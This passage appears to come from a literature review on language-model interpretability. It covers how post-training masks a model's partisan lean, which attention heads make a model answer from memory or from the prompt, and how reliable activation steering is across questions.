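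Tam used a sparse autoencoder to look for more specific content. This is a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of recurring patterns called features. Five features matched political themes, such as attacks on President Biden or support for progressive laws. They were active on a few prompts in the base model and on none in the post-trained one. Tam then added two of these features to each model's activations. Adding the anti-Biden feature made the base model call diversity programmes "a joke", while the post-trained model continued to describe what the programmes were for.

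Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but stops it from affecting the text. Each push moved both models' partisan scores by the same amount, which Tam cites as further support, but this would happen in any pair of networks. The score is a weighted sum of the activations, and adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations always changes that sum by a fixed amount.

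"Cuts" is also too strong, because Tam had already reversed the same post-trained model's conclusions by pushing along the whole partisan direction. The two experiments may have presented their prompts differently. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the model continued "Medicare for All would" like a newspaper column, even with the partisan direction deleted. In *The Neutral Mask*, it responded to the same words with a neutral summary, as a chatbot would. If only *The Neutral Mask* used the chat format, much of the neutrality may depend on that format. The format could also explain why the post-trained model's activations were so alike, since every prompt in chat format ends with the same marker.

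Post-training seems to have made this model's political lean harder to bring out without removing it. This agrees with what Pradhan and colleagues found in Ministral, and with the idea that post-training often has more effect on which views a model expresses than on which ones it can produce.

### Recalling an answer or copying one

Other researchers have studied which parts of the network determine whether a model answers from what it has learned or from what it has just read. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Jin, Cao and colleagues gave models a false sentence, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked for the capital. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly without the false sentence.

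Jin and colleagues traced the answer by disabling parts of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1,200 attention heads. Feed-forward blocks in the early layers first add information about the words in the prompt. Attention heads then carry the question to the last position, where the answer begins. In the later layers, some heads, called memory heads, retrieve "Paris" from what the model has learned, while others, called context heads, copy "Rome" from the prompt. When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking the last position's access to the word "Rome" made "Paris" even more likely.

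Across eight models, removing context heads raised the share of answers based on memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share based on the document from 50.3% to 88.8%. These changes are large, but they come from a test on world capitals, where each answer is a single name.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied longer answers from Llama 2 7B. The model was given an accurate document but sometimes contradicted it or added unsupported claims. Almost all of its attention heads (1,006 of 1,024) used the document less in these faulty answers than in the others. The heads most closely linked to the faults tended to be ones that copy text. The feed-forward blocks in the later layers also changed the predicted words more in faulty answers, which the researchers interpret as too much stored knowledge entering the answer. Disturbing these heads and blocks harmed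 the model's predictions more than disturbing others did, so they affect the output.

The two accounts disagree about the later feed-forward blocks. Jin and colleagues found that disabling them had little or no effect on the answer, while Sun and colleagues argue that they play a central part in the errors. The difference in tasks could explain this, since naming a capital needs one retrieval and a long answer needs many. Jeripity Venkata classifies heads as memory heads or context heads by their main function, because a head can do both jobs.

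This mechanism may help explain why models follow documents so readily, but it is harder to apply to opinions, because an opinion has no single stored answer to retrieve or single word to copy. Jin and Sun and their colleagues did not test opinions or differences between political topics.

### The reliability of steering

An average effect can hide cases where steering fails. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. For each question, they steered the activations at seven strengths and measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed. The slope of that change is the question's steerability, and a negative slope means steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

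Steerability varied widely even among questions about the same trait. In several sets, steering moved the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. An average can hide this. For example, if half the questions had a slope of 3 and half had a slope of −1, the average would be 1 and steering would seem to work.

Part of the variation came from the question format. Some traits were easier to steer when the target answer was "B" than when it was "A", even though the researchers had balanced the options when calculating the direction. The directions meant to represent these traits therefore also encoded something about the question's layout.

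The two models in the study tended to be steerable on the same sets of questions, so how well steering works may depend more on the subject than on the model. If that also holds for political topics, it could be worth testing whether newer models show the same differences between issues that Kim and colleagues found.

None of these researchers tested whether a network's internal representation of a topic predicts how stable the model's stance on that topic is. The closest result is about facts. Sturgeon and colleagues found a modest link between truth-probe scores and what a role-playing model would defend. Kim and colleagues found suggestive differences between issues in their steering experiment, but they did not measure whether rewording or argument changed the models' stances on those issues.

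A direct test would first record how clearly a model's activations favour one side on each of several hundred topics. It would then measure how often paraphrases, counter-arguments and retraining change the model's stance, and check whether the activations predict this on topics not used for fitting. The activations would also have to predict it better than the model's own answer probabilities, which are much easier to measure. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, those probabilities predicted well which implanted facts a model would adopt.
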